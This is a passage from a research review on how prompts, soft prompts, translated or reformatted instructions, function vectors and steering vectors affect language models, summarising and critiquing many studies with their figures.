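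Kervadec and colleagues then checked which units each prompt activated in the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Pairs of written prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers (a correlation of 0.60 in OPT-1.3b), but the correlation was only 0.13 when a written prompt was paired with a searched one. The researchers suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural input.

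The measurements don't establish that much. Different tokens activate different units, and the written prompts were near-paraphrases of one another, so the units they activate should overlap more with each other than with those activated by a random-looking string. Comparing English prompts with their translations would have shown how much overlap to expect between prompts that share a meaning but no words. The researchers also observed the units without switching any off, so we don't know which ones the answers depend on.

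Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) later made evil twins for 17 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. A simple classifier could distinguish the twins from ordinary sentences using the activations at the last token. It could barely distinguish ordinary sentences from random strings, so garbling alone doesn't explain the difference.

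They then set the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt to zero. In most layers, this harmed twins and ordinary prompts about equally, though it should have harmed twins more if they relied on a separate pathway. Predictions from a twin and its original also differed in the middle layers, then converged sharply in the last few. The two kinds of prompt evidently produce different activations, but there is little evidence so far that they depend on separate mechanisms.

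### Soft prompts that resemble the wrong text

A soft prompt has no words, so researchers have tried to read one by finding the vocabulary token closest to each of its vectors. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, show that this can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters, to do two things at once. The prompt had to solve a classification task and stay close to the vectors of an unrelated text $t$:

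$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \gamma \cdot \text{distance}(\text{prompt}, t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much closeness counts. They used 62 such texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences.

On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the tokens nearest to the prompt's vectors matched the chosen text almost word for word (an overlap score of 98.1%). So a prompt that classifies reviews could read as a request to write a question. Across the five tasks, the average loss of accuracy was at most 2.3%. Matching a chosen text while keeping accuracy was harder with prompts of only four vectors and easier with longer prompts and larger models.

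GPT-2 received vectors near those of the unrelated text, not the text itself, and the small differences between those vectors and the real words' vectors made it perform the task. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 ignores the meaning of instructions, but it does mean that nobody can learn how a soft prompt works by reading its nearest words.

Training a soft prompt doesn't require examples of the desired output. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) trained twenty vectors, placed after a request, with the sole aim of bringing a model's activations close to a target associated with German. Gemma-2-2B then answered in German 97% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 93% of the time, on 30 requests each. Real tokens chosen for the same target did worse. With a target twice as strong, Qwen's rate fell to 70% because many of its answers were empty.

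### A string chosen for its effect on activations

A small test from August 2026 did something similar with real tokens. In Steering Arena, a competition run by Soham Padia, people submit short strings meant to push a model's activations in a "pro-human" direction. Padia computed this direction from 135 pairs of more and less considerate responses. A string's score is how far it turns the activations towards that direction, averaged over 16 neutral prompts. The text the model then writes doesn't affect the score.

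The model is a base model. Padia's earlier post, *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, identifies it as OLMo-3-1125-32B and notes that it was not instruction-tuned. But Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data (as described earlier), so the model has seen more than ordinary web text.

The winning string is unreadable and came from an automatic search for high-scoring strings. It scored 0.108, while the best readable entry, a plain instruction to be kind, scored 0.040. To test whether the string also affected the model's behaviour, Padia put it before 50 openings about everyday friction, such as "When the new hire made a mistake, I". Raters compared the continuations with those the model wrote without a prefix, without knowing which was which. The one human rater preferred the text with the prefix 14 to 2, and two AI judges also scored it as kinder. Six nonsense words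 and a passage of fluent Italian, which both scored near zero, had no measurable effect.

So the string did more than exploit the scoring formula, and not every odd prefix makes the model kinder. Steering Arena lists two missing controls. Nobody has tested the winning string with its tokens shuffled, which matters because it contains three first names and the words "hurt", "calm" and "misunderstanding". The effect remained after Padia excluded continuations that repeated such words, but the words could still affect a continuation's tone without appearing in it.

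The larger gap is that the test didn't include a control string found by searching against a random direction. Padia notes that, in other published work, such strings have sometimes changed behaviour as much as strings aimed at a meaningful direction. Without that control, we can't say that the kindness comes from the chosen direction. The test also covers only one model and one direction, and every opening already involves how to treat another person.

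Padia first reported that the string with the most negative score made the model less kind, but then withdrew the claim because the model had mostly repeated itself. The human rater judged the repetitive text kinder, 14 to 3, apparently because text with no content is less unkind than a real opinion.

### What the three accounts can still explain

These results rule out any version of the instruction account in which a prefix must be a well-formed sentence. They don't rule out a looser version in which the model recovers a request from fragments, because most of the successful hard prompts contain relevant words. The continent prompt is harder to explain this way, because it has a topic but no recognisable request, and it still did better than sentences people wrote for the purpose.

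The surface account can't explain the effect of these strings by layout, because they have no consistent layout to imitate. Particular tokens clearly matter, above all the last one. But keywords can often be replaced with others of related meaning, so the model must be using more than their form.

The continent prompts and others like them were about 75 times as unpredictable for OPT-1.3b as written prompts, as measured by perplexity. This is consistent with the evidence account, because under Bayes' rule the value of even an improbable prefix depends on how well it separates the sources.

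The account has to explain why clean text follows a garbled prefix. Garbled text usually comes from a garbled document, so a good predictor should assign high probability to more garbled text. The searches hide this problem because they keep only strings that lead to the wanted output. One could test the account directly by taking the twin of a star-formation prompt and measuring how probable its tokens are after a passage about star formation and after passages on other subjects. If they aren't more probable after the star-formation passage, the twin probably doesn't work as evidence about the topic.

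## Translated, misspelled and reformatted prefixes

A prompt that people can't read can still have the effect of an ordinary one. Translating an instruction, misspelling it or changing its punctuation instead keeps the request readable but changes the tokens the model receives. "Write a recipe" and "Escribe una receta" have almost no tokens in common, and a typing error can split a familiar word into fragments that seldom occur together.

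If a prefix still has its effect after it is translated, misspelled or reformatted, that favours the instruction account, and if the effect disappears, that favours the surface account, but both inferences can fail. A model that ignores an instruction will behave the same way after translation, so a stable effect supports instruction following only if a different instruction would have changed the output. A model that follows English instructions may also fail with a Swahili one because it understands Swahili poorly, so losing the effect doesn't show that the model was responding to the surface form of the English.

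### English templates for questions in other languages

*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) compared English templates with Bing Translator translations of them on text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model. A template is the fixed wording around each question, such as a request to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The questions and demonstrations were in the test language in both cases. The table gives average accuracy on languages other than English.

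| Test | English template | Translated template |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 14 languages | 58.3% | 54.4% |
| Inference, 11 Indian languages | 49.6% | 38.7% |
| Paraphrase | 67.1% | 64.2% |
| Cause and effect | 77.6% | 73.1% |

English templates outperformed translated ones every time. Translation lowered scores most in the Indian languages, where the model did only about five points better than guessing among three answers.

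The comparison favours English, though, because the team chose its templates by their scores on English data, and the native versions were translations of those templates. When the team chose a template specifically for Haitian Creole, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (also tuned) on the cause-and-effect test rose from 72.0% to 75.6%, but the same procedure slightly lowered its score in Tamil. Translation errors may also have contributed to English's advantage, but they can't fully explain it, because Ahuja and colleagues cite an earlier study of XGLM, a multilingual base model, in which English prompts beat hand-written native prompts as well as translated ones.

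Poor skill in the language is harder to rule out. The team measured it indirectly by translating the questions into English and using English demonstrations. Text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 59% to 67% on the 14-language inference test and from 75% to 95% on choosing the right ending for a story. GPT-4's accuracy on the Burmese stories rose from 77.6% to 93.2%. For widely used languages the gain was small or absent, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got slightly worse at recognising paraphrases.

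Having to read the questions in some languages evidently hurt these models' performance a lot. They would have had the same trouble reading a translated instruction, even if they relied entirely on its meaning. Tokenization may be part of the cause, since OpenAI's tokenizer splits an average Tamil or Malayalam word into about ten pieces. On six tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse in languages with more pieces per word. Such languages also tend to have less pretraining data, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two causes the problem.

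### Translated and irrelevant instructions in a base model

Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), in *BUFFET*, better isolated the effect of the instruction's language. They kept the demonstrations and questions in the test language and put either an English instruction or its machine translation in front. Their models included BLOOM-7B, a multilingual base model, and BLOOMZ-7B, its instruction-tuned version. The scores in the table are averages over languages, and their scales differ between tasks.

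| Task | BLOOM, English instruction | BLOOM, translated | BLOOMZ, English instruction | BLOOMZ, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 85.3 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 64.7 |
| Answering questions | 39.2 | 7.0 | 44.5 | 43.7 |
| Finding names | 25.0 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Writing questions | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Summarising | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 10.9 |

Translating the instruction made little difference to BLOOM, the base model, except in question answering, where its score collapsed. The score fell in all eight languages, including Swahili (from 57.5 to 4.5) and Bengali (from 58.2 to 11.9). BLOOM had done well in those two languages with the English instruction, so it could read the passages. It also got no worse at writing questions about the same passages in the same languages. No obvious account of prefixes predicts this combination, and a fault in one set of prompts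 may be the better explanation. BLOOMZ kept its score, but its developers had trained it on this question-answering dataset, so it may hardly have needed the instruction.

The stable results support the instruction account only if BLOOM was using the instruction. Asai and colleagues checked this on the task of writing questions. They compared four relevant English instructions with an irrelevant one, to rate an Amazon review. All prompts contained four correct demonstrations. The scores measure overlap with the reference questions. mT0 is an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters.

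| Instruction | BLOOM: Finnish | Russian | Swahili | mT0: Finnish | Russian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (range of four) | 8.7–9.3 | 4.3–4.4 | 9.1–10.8 | 5.0–7.1 | 5.3–7.7 | 3.1–9.0 |
| Rate an Amazon review | 9.2 | 4.4 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

BLOOM wrote equally good questions whichever instruction it received, so its stable performance on this task when the instruction was translated is not evidence that it followed the instruction. The Swahili scores are the most informative, because BLOOM's pretraining data did not include Finnish or Russian.

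mT0 comes closer to passing both halves of the test. Its score for writing questions barely changed when the instruction was in another language (15.3 to 14.6 on average), but the irrelevant instruction reduced it to almost nothing. That is what one would expect if mT0 tried to rate a review that wasn't there.

This doesn't show that base models can't use instructions, because demonstrations can make an instruction redundant, as de Wynter found. A test without demonstrations would be better. Asai and colleagues report scores for that case, but the scores are identical to the first decimal place for all five instructions in both models, which looks more like a mistake than a real result.

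Translating an instruction can also change the language of the answer. When asked in English to summarise an article in another language, ChatGPT often wrote the summary in English. It almost always answered in the article's language when the request was in that language too, and its score rose from 5.4 to 11.4. The evidence account predicts this, but ordinary instruction following would also explain it, since the request didn't specify a language and a person might reasonably answer in the language of the request.

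### Long instructions and safety prefixes

Two studies from 2026 translated much longer material, but only for instruction-tuned models. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into three languages, and kept the user's messages in English. This system prompt is a long list of rules and descriptions placed before the conversation. Each of 22 test messages checked one of the rules, and the table gives average adherence, where 1 is perfect.

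| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

On average, models kept most of their adherence to the prompt's rules when it was translated, and Mistral's adherence improved. The prompt caused less of this adherence than the averages suggest, because a model may avoid emojis without being told to. The averages also obscure large changes in opposite directions. For example, one rule forbids using a task-list tool while saving code changes. Haiku always followed it in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse.

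Some translations changed the prompt's meaning or formatting as well as its language. "Explore" is the name of a tool in the English prompt, but the Spanish version used the ordinary verb *explorar*, and Haiku's score on the relevant test fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The Mandarin version of another rule put the word for "prefer" in bold, and Haiku's score on it doubled. Nobody had checked the translations with native speakers, and each test had only three trials.

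Mason attributes the differences to social register, arguing that commands carry different force in different languages and that models have learned this. Rewriting the rule about saving code as a list of facts ("Disabled: TodoWrite") reduced the variation between languages by 81%, and Haiku then followed it in Mandarin. But the rewrite also replaced a conditional sentence with a simple list. In a wider comparison of the rules, Mason counts plain commands such as "Don't do X" among the declarative ones that translate well. A simpler explanation is that conditional rules are harder to translate or to follow than unconditional ones.

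*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tested a safety prefix in sixteen languages. Ten copies of a model played people in a residential facility whose supervisor becomes increasingly coercive. A prefix of about 200 tokens told some or all of them to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. Giving the prefix to more of the characters lowered an index of "collective pathology" in English but raised it in Japanese. Overall, the prefix lowered the index in eight languages and either raised it or had no clear effect in the other eight. The improvement in English held in three model families, but the reversal in Japanese did not.

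It isn't clear whether this was a test of translation, because Fukui describes the prefix as English throughout in one part of the methods section and as translated into every language in another. The index is also an odd measure of harm. It rises with sexual vocabulary and with private thoughts in brackets or asterisks, and it falls with protective vocabulary. A prefix that asks for ethical reasoning could lead characters to write more private thoughts, which would raise the index even if nobody behaved worse. The results are a good reason to test a safety prefix in every language it will be used with, but they are weak evidence about how prefixes work.

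### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Changing only the format avoids the problem of language skill. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a program called FormatSpread that generates formats a person might plausibly choose. It varies the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the spacing, the capital letters and the numbering of options. The wording and order of the demonstrations stay the same. For a set of formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy:

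$$\text{spread} = \max_i \operatorname{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \operatorname{acc}(p_i).$$

The study tested four base models (three sizes of LLaMA-2, and Falcon-7B) and two tuned models (Falcon-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo) on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The widest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

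The 76 points compare the best and worst formats on a single task, and trying more formats can only widen such a gap. Single edits usually changed accuracy much less. When the team took the most probable permitted answer as the model's answer, only 11% of edits changed accuracy by five points or more. A few had very large effects, as in these examples.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
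|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Label two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Change "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The first task was to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Guessing at random would give about 25%, so a score of 4.3% means the model was consistently choosing wrong labels. The colons may have changed which label it favoured without affecting how well it could tell the passages apart. If so, part of this sensitivity concerns the choice of answer word, which Webson and Pavlick also found to matter more than the instruction.

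Some kinds of edit had more predictable effects than others. In LLaMA-2-7B, the choice of punctuation after a label produced clearly separate ranges of accuracy on 22% of tasks, and the style of numbering did so on 10%. Capital letters never did, helping on some tasks and hurting on others, as in the table. A series of small edits was also unpredictable. Accuracy rose or fell steadily over two successive edits about a third of the time, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order.

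Larger models and tuned models were still sensitive to formatting. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the median spread was 17.1 points for the base model LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This gap is only weak evidence that tuning helps, because the two models differ in far more than tuning. Falcon-7B and its tuned version allow a more direct comparison, and the tuned version still had substantial spreads.

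These results count against any version of the instruction account in which a base model extracts the meaning of a prefix and discards the rest. They don't show that the model misunderstood the instruction, whose meaning was the same in every format. Under the evidence account, models trained on similar web text should roughly agree about which formats usually precede good answers, but Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the formats that suited different models. The surface account allows for sensitivity to format but doesn't predict which formatting changes will matter.

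Differences in format also make comparisons between models less reliable. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. Most comparisons of base and tuned models, including many of those with URIAL, use only one format or a few.

FormatSpread doesn't test misspellings. The closest evidence from base models is Duan and colleagues' experiment, but it made the mathematics problems unreadable, not the prefix. A misspelled "translate into French" is also much easier to understand than an unreadable problem. A direct test would misspell only the instruction and compare the effect with that of an equally small edit that changes its meaning, such as replacing "French" with "Finnish".

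### One character between demonstrations

More recent tuned models are still sensitive to format. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character that separates demonstrations. It tested thirty separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

| Instruction-tuned model | Worst character | Average | Best character |
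|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 39.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 43.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 69.3% | 78.6% |

GPT-4o's range of 46 points is the widest, but its average is much closer to its best score than to its worst. The worst separator for both GPT-4o and Gemma was a question mark, which isn't neutral in a list of questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the four open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points.

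A separator shows where one example ends and the next begins, and some characters do this better than others. When looking up a word in a list, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct entry's attention score was 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that it contained multiple-choice questions with answers, and naming the character that separated them. Averaged over the separators, Qwen's MMLU score rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of common sense rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. Other gains were as small as 1.5 points. So a tuned model that is very sensitive to punctuation can still use an instruction about it. But the added line also describes the task, so the team would need a control prompt that names the wrong character to find out how much of the gain came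 from identifying the separator.

Training was less successful. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ordinary instruction data while randomly varying the separator in its chat format, but the model did not become less sensitive to the choice of separator. They suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with demonstrations, so the model never had to learn that different separators between demonstrations mean the same thing.

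## What a prefix changes inside the model

The effects of translating and reformatting a prefix are too mixed to settle what the model responds to, so researchers have searched the activations for a representation of the task itself. If an instruction, a set of demonstrations and a translation all produced the same internal state, that would support accounts in which the meaning of a prefix matters.

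### Finding a function vector

A base model that has just read the names of several countries, each followed by its capital, will usually name the capital of the next country too. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many such prompts and keep those where it names the right capital. For each head $h$, average its output at the last token to get $\bar o_h$.
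2. Shuffle the capitals in the demonstrations, so that "Paris" might follow "Japan".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with $\bar o_h$. The head's score is the gain in the probability of the right capital:

$$\text{score}(h) = P(\text{capital} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ o_h \leftarrow \bar o_h) - P(\text{capital} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

4. Average the scores over many shuffled prompts and tasks, and choose the set $A$ of heads with the highest averages. The function vector for capitals is the sum of their average outputs on that task, $v = \sum_{h \in A} \bar o_h$.

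The team used only ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. They used the same ten for every task, so the vectors for capitals and for antonyms differ only in the averages that are summed.

To test a vector, the team gave the model a country with no demonstrations and added the vector to the activation at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, this raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B, counting only items the model got right with ten demonstrations. For capitals, accuracy reached 83.2%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but when the team added the capital vector, it continued with Amsterdam.

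The vector is an average over many countries, so it can't contain the answer. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the later layers have to act on it. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a task rather than performing it.

They also converted the capital vector into token probabilities. The top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so part of the vector's effect may come from making all capitals more probable. To check, they built new vectors that matched the originals only on their top 100 tokens. The new capital vector gave 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the original, but the new antonym vector gave only 4.8%, against 48.2%. A list of likely answers therefore explains much of the capital vector's success but very little of the antonym vector's.

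Some vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Researchers took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations of that task. The same method failed for translating the last word, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for demonstrations, so tasks don't always split neatly into parts.

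### Copying or inferring the task

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, offer a simpler explanation of how demonstrations work. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads in twelve base models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

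Disabling function-vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also did some harm in the first test, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. A second test therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

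These results are evidence against a version of the surface account in which demonstrations work mainly by letting the model copy repeated strings. The ability may still begin with copying. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and they saw no heads change in the other direction.

The words used as answers in the demonstrations still matter, because the function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mostly to them. When those answers were shuffled, GPT-J's accuracy on items it had got right with correct demonstrations was 39.1%, compared with 5.5% without demonstrations. The drop from shuffling was much larger than the one Min and colleagues found with random labels. Many of their tasks had only a few possible labels, whereas a country's capital could be any of nearly two hundred cities.

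### Vectors from instructions

Demonstrations that pair countries with their capitals don't state the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to prompts that state the task, such as "Map country names to their capitals". A larger model wrote these instructions, and the researchers used the five that worked best for each task. They replaced the shuffled demonstrations with uninformative text of similar length and probability: random-looking tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles, and instructions for other tasks.

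In the best models, adding the resulting vector to a prompt with no instruction raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Base Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, partly because a third of the way through its layers was a poor place to add the vector.

The heads were mostly different from those for demonstrations. The lists of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B is still about ten times what chance would give, since two random lists of 20 from its 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

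Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, possibly because they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the benefit came from stronger steering.

### What this means for base models

The study gives some evidence that base models can follow instructions. The method needs prompts on which the model succeeded, so Davidson and colleagues dropped any task where a model didn't answer at least 20 items correctly with each of its five best instructions. On every remaining task, the base models therefore gave many correct answers from an instruction alone.

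Base Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B also became nearly as accurate as their tuned versions when given a vector from the tuned version. (The vectors had little or slightly negative effect in the two Llama-3.2 models.) The base weights must already contain most of what is needed to carry out these tasks once they are specified.

However, the base models' own instruction vectors were weaker. In OLMo 2 7B, the vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences between answers, but changed little after the final reinforcement learning stage. When an experimenter moves a vector from a tuned model to a base model, the tuned model has already inferred the task from the instruction. The transfer is therefore good evidence that a base model can do the task, but it isn't evidence that the base model can infer the task from an instruction.

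Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied that earlier step in base and tuned OLMo 2 models. They used pairs of instructions with the same input, such as stating an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. They copied the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark into a run that contained only the animal's name and a filler token. This improved the rank of the right answer in both base and tuned models.

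Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base models form the same summaries of instructions as tuned models, but that only instruction tuning enables those summaries to determine which later computations process the input. Davidson and colleagues found that base OLMo 2 7B responded well to a vector from its tuned version, which fits this conclusion if tuning mainly changes the summary. Xu similarly found that base Gemma 2 had a direction for explaining by analogy that hardly affected what it wrote. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues call instruction tuning "indispensable" for this step, which seems too strong because base models can answer many items correctly from an instruction alone.

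### Heads that name the task

The heads used for instructions and demonstrations overlap much more when they are chosen a different way. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted each head's output into words and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head produced "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a prompt that only paired England with London and Korea with Seoul. Another head produced "opposite" when the prompt asked for an antonym.

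On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. But the criterion was loose, since a head qualified if a single suitable word appeared among its top ten in at least 10% of prompts. The instruction about Japan contains the word "city", so the head might only be repeating it. The prompt with demonstrations is better evidence because it doesn't contain the word.

The team then tested whether the heads affect the answer. They gave the model only "Japan:" and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from other prompts. Averages from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, but averages from prompts about currencies did not. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

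These results and those of Davidson and colleagues may both be right. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, and many heads could do that without producing a word for the task. Instructions and demonstrations might activate a common set of heads that identify the task, and other heads specific to each kind of prompt. The main results on shared heads come from a tuned model. Base models also have shared heads, but fewer for most tasks.

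The shared heads may also explain why small changes in wording or format can matter so much. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms varied fourfold across prompts. Prompts that led to right answers activated the heads more strongly than prompts that led to wrong ones, and strengthening the heads fixed some of the failures. A model can therefore identify the task from a badly formatted prompt and still fail because another tendency, such as free association, is stronger.

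### When the task representation forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's representation of a task builds up steadily as it reads more demonstrations. They used pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each demonstration had a question marked "Q:" and an answer marked "A:". The team took the activation from one token and inserted it at the corresponding place in a prompt without demonstrations, to see whether the model would then do the task.

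Copying the activation at the colon just before an answer into another run worked well for making that run perform the task, and it worked better with more demonstrations. Copying activations from the other formatting tokens, such as the letters "Q" and "A", mostly failed. Yet a simple classifier could identify which of fourteen tasks the prompt contained from the activations at all of these tokens. So a model can carry information about a task throughout a text, even though the activations at only a few positions can make another run perform it.

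A single inserted activation does not capture every task. On counting the colours or fruits in a short list, it recovered less than half the accuracy that 32 demonstrations gave, although the models did learn from the demonstrations. It also had less influence on answers with several independent parts. A real prefix stays in the text, so the model can attend to it again for each part.

The model may summarize instructions at a different stage. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a usable summary at the end of the instruction, before the model had read the input. They also found that copying activations from two layers at once often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In one task, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked well, and much better than copying either alone. Li and colleagues mainly copied one layer at a time, so they may have missed representations at other tokens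 that depend on several layers together.

### Function vectors across languages

Two studies from 2026 tested whether function vectors depend on the language of the demonstrations. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using demonstrations of English words translated into French, German or Spanish. Each vector made the correct translation rank higher among probable next tokens in all ten languages they tried, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", the token that gained most in Gemma-2-2B was the Italian *parola*, although none of the vectors came from Italian demonstrations.

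Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every translation direction. Removing the vector's direction from the activations made translations worse in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two points.

This is good evidence of a shared signal for translation, but weak evidence of accurate translation. A word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement, even though the model would still almost never write it. Demonstrations in French specify both that the model should translate and which language it should use, but the vector seems to carry mostly the instruction to translate. The choice of language must depend on other information in the prefix.

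*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, labelling the emotions in a sentence. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for Qwen3-8B, a tuned model, prompted with an instruction but no demonstrations. Each row uses a vector extracted from demonstrations in one language.

| Vector from | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
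|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

A vector from another language helped almost as much as one from the same language. The vectors also pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96. Comparing vectors for two different tasks would help interpret these figures, since vectors from the same heads may be similar whatever the task.

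The vectors might work partly by making emotion words more probable. In one test, Xue and colleagues added misleading labels such as colours and nations to the prompt, and the model's score on English sentences fell to 0.6. For example, it labelled a frightened remark "yellow". A vector from Spanish demonstrations raised the score to 50.2. A good part of that gain would come from getting the model to choose an emotion at all.

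Both studies extracted vectors from demonstrations. Their results suggest that a model can represent a task in much the same way across languages, but neither study tested whether an English instruction and its translation produce the same vector. That comparison would be more directly relevant to the translated instructions in the previous section.

### Steering a base model without a prefix

Function vectors are one form of activation steering, and researchers can also train steering vectors, much as they train soft prompts. In *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a researcher who posts as Eriskii trained vectors for Qwen3-4B-Base with its weights frozen. The simplest version adds one vector after each of the model's 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in all. A version with three vectors per layer worked better. The training conversations came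 from the data used to tune Tülu 3, and 1,250 of them were enough for some of the best results.

With the vectors, the base model answered questions, called itself an AI assistant and often ended its turns correctly. On 25 short tasks graded by another language model, its scores approached those of the tuned Qwen3-4B. It had the most trouble stopping at the end of its turn. One of the better versions could manage about six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too.

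Eriskii interprets this as selecting a character the base model had already learned. That is plausible because 92,000 trained values can hardly store how to answer general questions. But the evaluation was small, and Eriskii warns that its ranking of the versions didn't always match what the conversations were like. The earlier objection about instruction data also applies, since Qwen3-4B-Base's pretraining data may have included assistant conversations.

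Eriskii added these vectors in full at every position, so they don't compete for attention as a prefix does. Even so, prefixes worked better than steering when Macocco and colleagues tried to make base models write about a concept.

### Matching an added token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when steering can do exactly what a prompt token does. They consider one attention head in one layer. As in the earlier derivation, the head gives each token a score $s$ and outputs the average of the tokens' values $v$, weighted by score. Suppose the prompt gains a token $P$. To get the same output without it, one can change an existing token $n$ so that it plays both parts:

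$$s_n' = s_n + s_P, \qquad v_n' = \frac{s_n v_n + s_P v_P}{s_n + s_P}.$$

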